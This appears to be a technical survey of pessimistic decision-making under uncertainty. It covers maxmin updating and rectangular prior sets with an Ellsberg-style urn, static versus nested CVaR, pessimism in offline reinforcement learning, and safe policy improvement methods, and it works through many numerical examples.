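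Both bets win on yellow, so an agent that switches to red after hearing "not yellow" has in effect chosen "red or yellow", the bet it turned down. This lowers its guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the prize is $90 and the agent starts with "red or yellow", which it values at $30. It will pay $20 to exchange this for "black or yellow", which it values at $60. If it then hears that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $20 to switch from black, now valued at $0, to red, valued at $30. It ends up with the same winnings as its original bet, minus $20 if the ball is yellow and $40 if it isn't. An agent that foresees its own switch will avoid the first trade, but it would pay up to $30 not to hear the announcement.

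The bet on "black or yellow" was safe because each black ball missing from the urn is replaced by a yellow one. The agent goes wrong when, after the announcement, it considers an urn full of yellow balls but ignores how often the bet would have won with that urn.

### The price of consistency

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Epstein and Schneider showed that such reversals cannot happen if the set of priors is rectangular. Here, a set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the news with other priors' beliefs about what follows each piece of news always gives a prior in the set. Conversely, a maxmin agent that updates every prior by Bayes' rule is guaranteed to avoid reversals only if its set is rectangular. The result assumes that every possible announcement has positive probability under every prior. The urn meets this condition if at least one ball is yellow, and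 adding that assumption barely changes the numbers.

An agent whose set isn't rectangular can enlarge it until it is. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the possible announcements, the enlarged set contains every distribution of the form

Q = Σ_i P₀(E_i) · P_i(· | E_i),

where P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ may be different members of the original set. Bastianello and colleagues compare this to adding experts to a panel, each assembled from the opinions of the existing ones.

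In the urn example, one of the new experts takes the probability of "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls, and the probability that a non-yellow ball is red from an urn with 60 yellow balls. Both probabilities are 1, so this expert is certain that the ball is red, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. The table shows the effect on three bets.

| Bet | Worst chance at the start | Worst chance after "not yellow" | Worst chance at the start, enlarged set |
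|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

With the enlarged set, the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never changes its mind. It gives up a known 2/3 chance of the prize for a chance that is only guaranteed to be at least 1/3, so its overcaution lowers its guaranteed expected winnings by 1/3 of the prize.

The last row is stranger, because the agent with the enlarged set still prefers red even though the chance of drawing red is known to be exactly 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" exactly 2/3. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and argue that the coming announcement has made both bets more uncertain. They also quote an objection from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who consider consistency compelling only for comparisons that unknown probabilities don't affect. The objection seems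 right here, because the announcement doesn't change the draw, the urn or the prize, and an agent that ignored the announcement would win twice as often as one that bet on red.

The enlargement also depends on what the agent expects to be told. If the announcement will be "red" or "not red", the original set is already rectangular, and "black or yellow" keeps its value of 2/3. Lim (2026) warns in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that statisticians often call a set rectangular without specifying the order in which information arrives. A designer who wants consistency has to know what the agent will observe and when.

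### Whether the opponent moves before or after the news

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) attributes these reversals to a confusion between two games. In both, a bookie who wants the agent to lose picks a distribution from the set. In one game the bookie picks before the agent observes anything, and in the other the bookie picks after seeing the same observation as the agent.

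One of their examples shows how much this can matter. An agent sees a signal, 0 or 1, and must predict an outcome, also 0 or 1. The signal has a 90% chance of being 0 under hypothesis 1 and a 90% chance of being 1 under hypothesis 2. Under either hypothesis, the outcome has a 90% chance of being 1 after the likelier signal and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that always predicts 1 is wrong 18% of the time under either hypothesis, and no rule has a lower worst-case error.

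Now suppose the agent sees signal 0 and looks for the worst case again. The probability of outcome 1 is 90% under hypothesis 1 and 10% under hypothesis 2. The agent does best in the worst case by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. The same happens after signal 1, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees. This happens because updating each hypothesis separately leaves both in the set on equal terms, although signal 0 is nine times as likely under hypothesis 1.

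Tossing the coin is correct if the bookie picks the hypothesis after seeing the signal, because always predicting 1 could then be wrong 90% of the time. If the bookie picks first, the agent should keep to its plan. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing. If the bookie picks second, more information can leave the agent worse off because the bookie receives it too. Grünwald and Halpern also prove that when the set is rectangular, updating and minimizing again is optimal even if the bookie picks first.

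Most agents face no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge. As with coin tosses, the choice between fixing the worst case in advance and reassessing it along the way depends on whether the source of the bad case can react. An announcement about the ball doesn't change what was in the urn, but a burglar who watches the same security camera as the guard can choose a route after seeing what the guard sees.

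Lim examines the same choice, which statisticians call ex ante versus conditional Γ-minimax. Ex ante minimax picks the decision rule with the best worst case before the data arrive, and conditional minimax picks the action with the best worst case afterwards. Lim shows that the conditional rule is equivalent to planning in advance with the enlarged, rectangular set, which can include beliefs that the decision maker has explicitly rejected.

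In Lim's example, a government is considering a policy tested elsewhere. The effect in the test population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. The effect at home may differ from this by up to 1 in either direction, but the government believes that the difference averages out to zero, so the expected effect at home is 0. Suppose a study will reveal the effect in the test population. The worst expected effect at home is −3 if the study finds −2 and +1 if it finds +2. Conditional minimax therefore gives an average score of −1 to adopting the policy whatever the study finds. That score assumes a difference of −1 in both cases, which contradicts the belief that the difference averages out to zero. The more accurate the study, the lower this option scores, even though it doesn't depend on the result.

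Lim concludes that conditional minimax is justified only if the decision maker's beliefs about the effect at home can vary independently for each effect in the test population. In such cases, more informative data never lower the conditional rule's expected value. The theorem assumes that each finding has the same probability under all the priors, so it doesn't strictly cover the urn example. Still, the agent had just as clearly ruled out an urn that contains only red balls.

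Rules other than a plain minimum face a similar condition. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, express it as an equation: valuing the whole plan at once must give the same result as first valuing what follows each piece of news and then valuing the gamble over the news. The two results always agree for ordinary expected values, but often differ for pessimistic rules.

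### The same conflict with known risks

The conflict does not depend on unknown probabilities. It also arises when the agent knows all the probabilities but wants protection from bad luck.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure for this purpose. At level α, it is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total loss over the whole run. Nested CVaR applies it to the loss at the last step, adds the result to the loss at the step before, applies it again, and so on back to the start.

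Suppose two fair coin flips each give a loss of 0 or 1, and let α be one half. The total loss is 2 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. The worst half of cases consists of 2s and 1s in equal parts, so static CVaR is 1.5. Nested CVaR starts with the second flip, where the loss in the worst half of cases is 1. The total is then 1 or 2 depending on the first flip, and the worst half of that is 2, so nested CVaR is 2. With 100 flips, static CVaR is about 54 and nested CVaR is 100.

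We can explain the gap by again imagining an opponent, this time one who can change the odds within limits. Static CVaR at level one half is the highest expected cost the opponent can cause by at most doubling the probability of any complete sequence of flips. The opponent raises the probability of two costly flips from 1/4 to 1/2. Under nested CVaR, the opponent can double the probability of the costly outcome at every flip, so each flip is certain to cost 1. Static CVaR is therefore a form of per-policy pessimism with one limit for the whole run, while nested CVaR is per-step pessimism with a new limit at each step.

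*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how these choices affect behavior, using an agent that maximizes its average reward over the worst tenth of cases (its CVaR). From the start, the agent can move right, which earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, the worst tenth of cases are those in which the agent reaches B. The gamble yields 0.7 on average there, so planning to gamble gives a CVaR of 0.7, while planning to take the certain option gives 0. Once the agent is at B, however, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are −2, so it prefers the certain 0.

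Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of handling this. Fixed CVaR reapplies the static measure at every state, so the agent plans to gamble and then declines to. Precommitted CVaR evaluates everything from the starting point, so the agent gambles as planned. Under nested CVaR, the agent takes the certain 0 at B and plans to do so from the beginning.

They then add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at B, it now receives a reward of −5 if three further events occur in a row, each with probability 0.1. From the start, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. But each event makes up exactly the worst tenth of the possible outcomes at its step, so nested CVaR carries the full −5 back to the start. Under nested CVaR, the agent therefore moves left at the start for a guaranteed −4. The other two versions are barely affected.

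In a grid with a lava pit along the bottom edge, the three versions behave differently again. The agent starts at the top left and can earn 3 by reaching the right side, lose 2 by quitting on the left or lose 15 by slipping into the pit. With α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at once. The precommitted agent keeps heading right even from the row next to the pit. The fixed agent starts toward the right side, but if it slips down a row it turns back to quit, giving up the reward after already taking the risk.

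Nested CVaR can lead an agent to reject even a long series of good bets. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) consider a chain of gambles that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At level 0.1, a single gamble scores −1. Four of them score about 0.88 under static CVaR, because the losses rarely occur together, but −4 under nested CVaR.

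Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR at the same level. The same paper describes an agent that has a 5% chance of dying at each step and receives a reward of 1 if it survives. Over two steps, its chance of dying is 9.75%. Static CVaR at level 0.1 lets the opponent multiply this chance by ten, which leaves a 2.5% chance of survival and a score of 0.025. Nested CVaR multiplies the risk at each step by ten, to 50%, which leaves a score of 0.25. Nesting can therefore understate harms that need only one bad step out of many, although it exaggerates harms that require a long run of bad luck.

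Anyone who can insert unlikely disasters into the agent's model can exploit either version. Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that an outcome with arbitrarily small probability can change static CVaR by any amount if it is bad enough. Against a nested agent, a moderate loss at the end of several unlikely steps is enough, as in the −5 example.

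### Commitment, budgets and nesting

Commitment is the simplest remedy. The agent finds the plan with the best worst case, or the best static CVaR, and follows it to the end. In the urn example, it keeps its bet on black and its guaranteed 2/3. Commitment is easier for a program than for a person because a designer can store the plan and turn off replanning. But the stored plan has to cover everything that might happen. It can also look reckless later on. The precommitted agent keeps going in the row next to the lava pit, although it would have tried to quit if it had started there.

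When the probabilities are unknown, the agent can commit to a worst case instead of a list of actions. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in problems with finitely many outcomes and actions, the plan with the best worst case is also the best ordinary plan for one particular mixture of the priors. The agent can find this mixture at the start and then update it by Bayes' rule. In the prediction example, the mixture gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. After signal 0, hypothesis 1 has a probability of 90% and outcome 1 a probability of 82%, so the agent continues to predict 1. In the urn example, the prior with 60 black balls can be used in the same way. After "not yellow", black has a probability of 2/3, and the agent keeps its bet. The agent can thus learn from what it sees without choosing a new worst case. If several actions are equally good under the mixture, though, it must still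 choose among them as the original plan specifies, including any coin tosses.

For known risks, the agent can carry a budget. The method rests on another formula for the CVaR of a cost Z:

CVaR_α(Z) = min_u { u + E[max(Z − u, 0)] / α }.

Only costs above u count in the second term. For the two coin flips, u = 1 is optimal, and the formula gives 1 + (1/4)/(1/2) = 1.5. Once u is set, the agent only has to minimize the expected cost in excess of u. It can do this by ordinary backward calculation if the state includes how much of u is left after the costs so far.

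Gagne and Dayan describe an equivalent method that adjusts the risk level after each step. At B the level rises from 0.1 to 1, because the agent is already in the worst tenth of cases and every outcome from there counts. Good luck lowers the level. In the example with a 5% chance of death per step, an agent that starts at level 0.3 moves to 0.26 and then 0.22 as it survives, so it becomes more cautious. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the best policy for static CVaR depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. This adds little difficulty if the agent can observe its losses.

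Nesting requires no inherited budget, so a planner that takes over midway will reach the same decisions. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, make the case for it when the model is uncertain. Their agent has a probability distribution μ over the unknown parameters and updates it after every step. It averages over ordinary chance but applies a risk measure ρ, such as CVaR, to the uncertainty about the parameters:

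V_t(s, μ) = min_a ρ_μ( E[c + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′)] ),

where c is the cost of the step and s′ and μ′ are the next state and the updated distribution. The resulting plan is time-consistent, the agent can calculate it backward, and it takes account of what the agent will learn on the way. Lin and colleagues also compare the nested measure with a single measurement at the start in a three-stage problem, and the nested risk is never lower.

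Their method still penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same uncertainty. The expected number of successes in the two-stage job is 1 whatever p is, so uncertainty about p poses no risk to the total. Yet if p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, nested CVaR at level one half values the job at about 0.82. A rectangular set gives 0.8, and the small improvement comes from what the agent learns about p in the first stage.

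Shapiro and Li note that measures for the individual steps cannot reproduce static CVaR for the whole plan if each measure is coherent and depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Coherence means, among other things, that combining two risks never makes them worse. Only the ordinary average and the absolute worst case can be split into step-by-step measures that meet both conditions.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Shapiro and Li instead start from a given policy and construct measures under which it is time-consistent. At each state, they compare the policy with every alternative, but only on outcomes for which the alternative costs at least as much. The policy's own score is then always zero and no alternative can score lower, so the agent never has a reason to deviate. In effect, the measures describe the agent's commitment to its policy. The construction works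 for any policy, provided that each alternative sometimes costs at least as much. A foolish policy can easily meet this condition, so consistency alone is not evidence that a policy is good. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that the measures depend on the chosen policy and may score two gambles with identical probabilities differently.

The choice of remedy depends mostly on what can change after the plan begins. If the unknown is already fixed, as in the urn, commitment keeps the full guarantee, while nesting loses part of it. If an opponent can respond to each observation, the initial guarantee no longer holds, and the agent has to reassess at every step. If the risks are known, there is no opponent, and a budget gives the best static CVaR while keeping the agent to its plan.

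Using a budget also means deciding when the plan starts and ends. An agent that starts a new plan before each of the favorable gambles will refuse them all, because it values each one at −1, although it would accept four together, which it values at 0.88. When the risk is death, frequent restarts make the agent too bold, because it leaves earlier risks out of each new plan. A risk level of 0.1 is therefore unclear unless we specify whether it applies to an hour, a task or the agent's whole period of use.

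## Learning from fixed data: penalties on single actions or a bound on the whole policy

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed collection of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and can't try out actions while learning. The earlier sections took the agent's set of hypotheses as given, but an offline learner has to derive it from the records, which usually cover some actions well and others barely or not at all.

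An optimizer will tend to exploit those gaps. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a single decision. If the noise in a reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average over N trials has a standard error of 1/√N. Suppose one good action yields 1 on average and appears 100 times in the records, while 20 worthless actions yield 0 on average and appear once each. The good action's recorded average will be close to 1, but the highest of the 20 single results will typically be about 1.9. A learner that picks the highest average chooses a worthless action about 96% of the time. If it first subtracts two standard errors from each average, lowering the good action's by 0.2 and the others' by 2, it makes this mistake about 5% of the time.

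Longer tasks make the problem worse. When values are calculated backward from the last step, an overrated action late in the task raises the estimated value of every earlier state that can lead to it. The learner may then steer toward the part of the task where it has the least data.

### A penalty for every action

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, is ordinary backward calculation with a penalty at each state and action. An episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets the value after the last step to zero and then does the following for each step h, from H back to 1:

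1. For each state and action, it uses the records to estimate the expected reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), which is larger where the records are thinner.
3. It raises negative results to zero and caps the others at H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can yield.
4. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and this result becomes the state's value when the algorithm moves one step back.

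Suppose the penalty is 1/√N for an action with N trials. In a state at the last step, one action has an average reward of 0.6 over 100 trials and another has 0.9 over four trials. After the penalties they score 0.5 and 0.4, so the algorithm picks the first, and the state's value is 0.5. One step earlier, an action that always led to this state had an average reward of 0.3 over 25 trials. It scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without penalties it would have scored 1.2, with 0.9 of that coming from an average over only four trials.

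The guarantee requires that, with high probability, no estimate in the first step of the procedure is off by more than its penalty, for all states, actions and steps at once. Then the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. The expectation is taken over the path of the best policy, so only gaps in the records along that path affect the bound. This extends the argument for a single decision, where the pessimist's loss depended only on how much it underrated the best option. Jin and colleagues don't assume that the records cover everything, but the bound is large if the best policy passes through states missing from the records.

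When there are too many states to count trials separately, the learner can describe each state and action by a vector φ of d numerical features. In a linear MDP, expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The penalty is then

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step, and β grows in proportion to d · H, apart from a logarithmic term. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(N + 1). If pairs share features, records of one action also reduce the penalty on similar actions.

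This is per-step pessimism, since the procedure never checks whether a single model of the world could make all the estimates too high together.

### One lower bound for the whole policy

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate one lower bound for each policy instead. They start with a class ℱ of candidate value functions. For a given policy π, the true value function satisfies the Bellman equation with π's choice of actions in place of the best action. The learner measures how badly a candidate f violates this equation on n records of the form (s, a, r, s′). It first defines

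L(f′, f, π) = (1/n) Σ [f′(s, a) − r − γ · f(s′, π)]²,

where f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions that π might take in s′. The estimated violation is then

ℰ(f, π) = L(f, f, π) − min_{f′ ∈ ℱ} L(f′, f, π).

The subtraction is there because rewards and next states are partly random, so even the true value function has some squared error. The learner keeps every candidate whose violation is at most a threshold ε, finds the lowest value that any of them gives to the initial state s₀, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest:

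π̂ = argmax_π min_{f ∈ ℱ: ℰ(f, π) ≤ ε} f(s₀, π).

This is per-policy pessimism because a single f has to describe the whole policy. A candidate f can't give a low value to a well-recorded state unless the recorded rewards or its own values for the next states are also low.

Xie and colleagues need two assumptions. Realizability requires ℱ to contain, at least approximately, the true value function of every policy under consideration. Completeness requires that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in ℱ gives another function that is approximately in ℱ. Adding functions to ℱ helps with realizability but can break completeness. If both hold exactly, the learned policy falls short of any other policy π by at most something on the order of

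V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C · log(|ℱ||Π|/δ) / n).

V_max is the highest possible return, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and |ℱ| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies. C measures how much larger Bellman errors can be along π's path than in the records. C is 1 for the behavior policy that produced the records, so the learned policy can't be much worse than the behavior policy.

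In linear MDPs with few actions, Xie and colleagues' error bound is proportional to √(d/n), compared with √(d²/n) for pessimistic value iteration, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 features, their method needs about a hundredth of the data for the same guaranteed accuracy. Not all of this improvement comes from bounding the whole policy instead of penalizing single actions. The penalty in pessimistic value iteration depends on a d × d matrix, so the proof must cover a much larger family of value functions. Jin and colleagues note that splitting the data improves their factor of d. Xie and colleagues' bound also still averages a separate uncertainty for each state and action, so it does not shrink when errors cancel.

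The method is hard to use in practice because it requires a pessimistic evaluation of every policy in the class. Xie and colleagues therefore offer a workable version that improves one policy gradually. In each round it finds the f that minimizes f(s₀, π) + λ · ℰ(f, π), then shifts the policy's probabilities toward actions to which f gives high values. At the end it picks a policy at random from all the rounds and follows it for the whole episode.

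The ideal algorithm's error bound shrinks as n^(−1/2). The practical algorithm's bound shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/5), or n^(−1/3) in the linear case. Cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten therefore takes 100 times as much data with the ideal algorithm and 100,000 times as much with the practical one, or 1,000 times in the linear case. These are upper bounds, and Xie and colleagues consider their count of the possible policies conservative.

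A more recent result gives a strong statistical reason to want the policy-level bound anyway. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) scores a policy by its lowest long-run average reward under any transition model close enough to the recorded frequencies. The probability that this score is too high falls exponentially as the record gets longer. Among estimators whose probability of overestimating falls at least this fast, none is asymptotically less pessimistic. But finding the worst case is NP-hard in general because the set of models is non-rectangular, and the running time of the paper's evaluation algorithm grows exponentially with the numbers of states and actions.

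### How quickly penalties add up

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the estimate at each step has an independent error with standard deviation σ. Subtracting two standard deviations at every step lowers the total by 200σ. But the errors partly cancel when summed, so the total has a standard deviation of only √100 · σ = 10σ, and a bound two standard deviations below the total subtracts 20σ.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 100σ and both methods subtract 200σ. If the correlation between any two steps is only 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 33σ, and the bound on the total has to subtract 66σ. A badly calibrated sensor shifts every estimate in the same direction, unlike ordinary sampling noise in separately recorded states.

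The 20σ figure is valid only for a policy chosen without looking at the data. Suppose every step offers two equally good actions, and their estimates have independent errors. The policy that looks best takes the action with the higher estimate at each step, so its estimated total is too high by about 56σ on average. Subtracting 20σ from every policy's score doesn't change the ranking, and it leaves the winner's score about 36σ too high. A bound that holds for all 2¹⁰⁰ policies at once, with the same confidence, has to subtract about 73σ. The log |Π| term in Xie and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this effect of choosing among many policies.

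The policy-level bound is still well below the summed penalties of 200σ, but both now grow in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the bound previously grew with the square root. The tenfold advantage is therefore realistic for checking one or a few policies, but too optimistic for searching every possible combination of actions.

### Why a per-action rule can come out ahead

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares the methods in single-step problems. The learner sees a state and picks an action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights θ. Jin and colleagues' rule here amounts to choosing the worst plausible θ separately for each state, while Xie and colleagues' rule chooses one θ for all states.

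Except for a constant factor, the first rule subtracts the average length of a set of vectors, one per state, and the second subtracts the length of their average. The length of the average is never greater than the average length, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. This is Jensen's inequality again, and the gap between 200σ and 20σ is a special case of it.

So it may seem surprising that the same paper recommends a third rule, PUNC, which generalizes per-action lower confidence bounds and has a better guarantee than Xie and colleagues' rule. Let v be a vector that describes how thinly the records cover the best policy in each of d directions. Leaving out shared factors and logarithms, the two bounds on the loss are

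PUNC: |v₁| + … + |v_d|
Xie and colleagues' rule: √d · √(v₁² + … + v_d²).

The first is never larger than the second. They are equal if all entries of v are the same size, and the first is smaller by a factor of √d if only one entry is nonzero. Li, Ma and Srebro construct a problem in which Xie and colleagues' rule is actually worse by this factor, so it needs about d times as much data.

This is all consistent with the case for policy-level bounds, because both rules use one worst θ for the whole policy. After rescaling, PUNC takes that θ from a box and the other rule takes it from a sphere. If every state-action pair has its own weight, the box is rectangular, and per-policy pessimism gives the same result as a separate penalty for each action.

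The sphere did better in the earlier example with ten estimates because the return depended on the sum of all ten. If a policy depends on only one estimate, the worst case is 4.3 with the sphere and 2.8 with the box. With 1,000 estimates, the sphere's worst case is about 4 times smaller for the full sum, but the box's is about 8 times smaller for a single estimate. The sphere's advantage for the full sum grows only with the square root of a logarithm, so it disappears from a comparison that ignores logarithms.

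The box's weakness is that its shape depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features can change PUNC's bound by a factor of up to √d, while the sphere's bound stays the same. The comparison also gives little evidence of how errors build up over long episodes, since these problems have only one step. Jin and colleagues' rule is pessimistic in each state separately, so its guarantee has the advantage of holding for any distribution of states, while the other two methods rely on a known distribution.

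### Uneven penalties

The form of pessimism also matters when an agent faces situations missing from its training data. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained neural networks to control a two-jointed robot arm that reaches for the center of a circle. The shoulder could sit anywhere on the circle, but training used only four positions, 90 degrees apart. The correct movement is the same from every position, apart from the rotation.

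In one experiment, the researchers trained the networks on values they had deliberately set too low, either in the same way at all four positions (even pessimism) or in different ways (uneven pessimism). When the values were up to 1 too low, both kinds of network scored a perfect 1.0 in the training positions. In new positions, the networks with even pessimism scored 0.99 and those with uneven pessimism scored 0.68. When the pessimism was ten times larger, the networks with even pessimism still scored 0.99 in new positions, while those with uneven pessimism fell to 0.23.

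Penalties based on the number of trials are likely to be uneven in this way, because records rarely cover equivalent situations equally well. One remedy is to build the symmetry into training. In a separate experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained a standard offline algorithm on poor data from a single position, and it scored 0.32 in new positions. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.61, and penalizing the network for responding differently to the rotated copies raised it to 0.85. This remedy requires knowing the symmetry beforehand, and the experiments covered only this one task.

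### Choosing the worst model before the policy

Many practical methods estimate only the optimal value function instead of evaluating every policy. This function, usually written Q\*, gives the value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterward. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, works this way. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that pessimism about Q\* can fail even when the learner uses a single hypothesis throughout.

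Suppose two models fit the data. Under model 1, action x yields 1 and action y yields 0. Under model 2, x yields 0.49 and y yields 0.51. Per-policy pessimism scores each action by its lowest reward under either model, which is 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and so selects x. A learner that is pessimistic about Q* instead adopts the model whose best reward is lower. This is model 2, with 0.51, so the learner plays y, the best action under that model. If model 1 is true, the learner gets 0.

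The second learner's score of 0.51 is not a lower bound on what y would yield. For this learner, the imaginary opponent has to pick a model before the agent picks a policy, which gives the agent an advantage it won't have in reality. The two procedures differ only in the order of the minimum and the maximum, and min_M max_π is never below max_π min_M.

Liu and colleagues also prove that knowing Q* almost exactly may not be enough. In their construction, the first choice eventually leads to state A or state B. Q* gives both states the same value, because the best possible reward in each is 1. In B, a recorded action yields that reward. In A, the recorded action yields 0, and to get 1 the learner would have to guess between two untried actions, one of which yields −2. The learner therefore needs to find out which first choice leads to B, but Q* hardly helps, because the values of the two first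 choices may differ by an arbitrarily small amount. With enough states between the first choice and A or B, the amount of data needed can be arbitrarily large, even though the records cover the best policy well and ℱ meets the usual conditions.

Their remedy is to choose a policy, possibly one that randomizes, that never falls far short of a plausible model's best policy when evaluated under that model. The calculation gives less weight to a model if its best policy leads to states where its value function disagrees with the other plausible ones. Suppose action x yields 1 and action y yields 0 under one model, the reverse holds under the other, and a third action yields 0.99 under both. The method picks the third action, although it is not the best under either model.

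### When the records contain only totals

All of these methods assume that the data include a reward for every step, but many datasets contain only a result for the whole run, such as a final score. This makes per-step pessimism much more conservative. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a two-step run has a total reward of 1. Either step could have contributed nothing, so per-step pessimism gives the run a score of 0. Per-policy pessimism gives it a score of 1, because every division of the total adds up to 1.

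*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a policy-level method for data that record only the total reward of each run. For each policy it tries, the algorithm looks for one combination of step rewards and values that fits the recorded totals and makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behavior. To reach accuracy ε with episodes of H steps, it needs a number of runs that grows as H⁴/ε², and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The known lower bound is H³/ε² when the reward is recorded at every step, so for an episode of 100 steps, having only totals can mean collecting about 100 times as many runs. The main terms of the guarantee stay the same if the records show only which of two runs a person preferred, as in the data that developers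 use to train reward models for language models.

The result changes if a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Suppose that each of 20 steps has one right action out of two and that the recorded agent chose at random. Each action then appears in about half the runs, but only about one run in a million succeeds, and a failed run gives almost no information about which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs needed can grow as 2^H for H steps. If the records showed whether each step succeeded, one run would be enough to identify all 20 right actions. Pessimism can't make up for this missing information, whether it is applied per step, per episode or per policy.

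### Improving on a policy already in use

A hospital or company often has a policy that works acceptably and wants to replace it only with one that is at least as good. Researchers call this safe policy improvement and have tried both testing whole policies and restricting single actions.

Philip Thomas and colleagues test the whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes their approach as using importance sampling, which gives a recorded run more weight the more likely it would have been under the new policy. The weighted results give a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return, and the user adopts the policy only if the bound is high enough. The test has to use different runs from those used to choose the policy, to avoid the optimizer's curse.

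The test needs no model of the environment, but it can require an enormous amount of data. If the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one is deterministic, only one recorded run in 2^H matches the new policy at every step. For 20 steps, that is again about one in a million. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such tests need grows exponentially with episode length.

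Their own method restricts single actions. If the records show that an action was tried in a state fewer than N_min times, where N_min is a chosen threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. Suppose the old policy takes actions a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only c falls below the threshold. The new policy keeps c at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of a and b looks better in a model estimated from the data. Even if the model overestimates c by chance, the new policy can't choose c more often.

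Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

(4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · log(2SA · 2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is very loose. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the first term falls to a tenth of V_max only when N_min is about 33 million. A user with an ordinary dataset has to set N_min far lower and rely on experiments instead of the theorem. Laroche and colleagues report that their method was safer than existing ones on randomly generated MDPs and also had a higher average return. Two competing methods based on robust MDPs required a safety test, which no policy ever passed in these experiments.

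The restriction is overcautious in its own way, because the new policy must keep taking a rare action even if the few existing trials went badly. A variant lets the new policy take rare actions less often than the old one, but never more often. The proof no longer applies to this variant, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in their experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a limit on how far the policy may change, which is tighter where uncertainty is higher.

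Marek Petrik and colleagues proposed a policy-level alternative that evaluates the old and new policies under the same model and looks for the model in which the new one compares worst:

max_π min_M [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_old, M)],

where ρ is the expected return. Errors that affect both policies equally cancel. If a new delivery route differs from the old one only in its last few streets, uncertainty about traffic on the shared part doesn't count against the change. Comparing a pessimistic score for the new route with an ordinary estimate for the old one would count it in full. But Petrik and colleagues proved that this problem, too, is NP-hard. For short episodes and a handful of candidate policies, a direct test of each whole policy avoids both the hard optimization and the need for a model. In long episodes such a test rarely has enough matching runs, and restricting the rarely seen actions is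 the more practical choice.

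## Safety limits on each step, each episode or the average

Safe policy improvement evaluates a policy by one number, its expected return, so a delivery robot could make up for extra collisions by driving faster. To prevent this trade, designers count harm separately and limit it. They must then decide whether the limit applies to every step, each episode or only an average.

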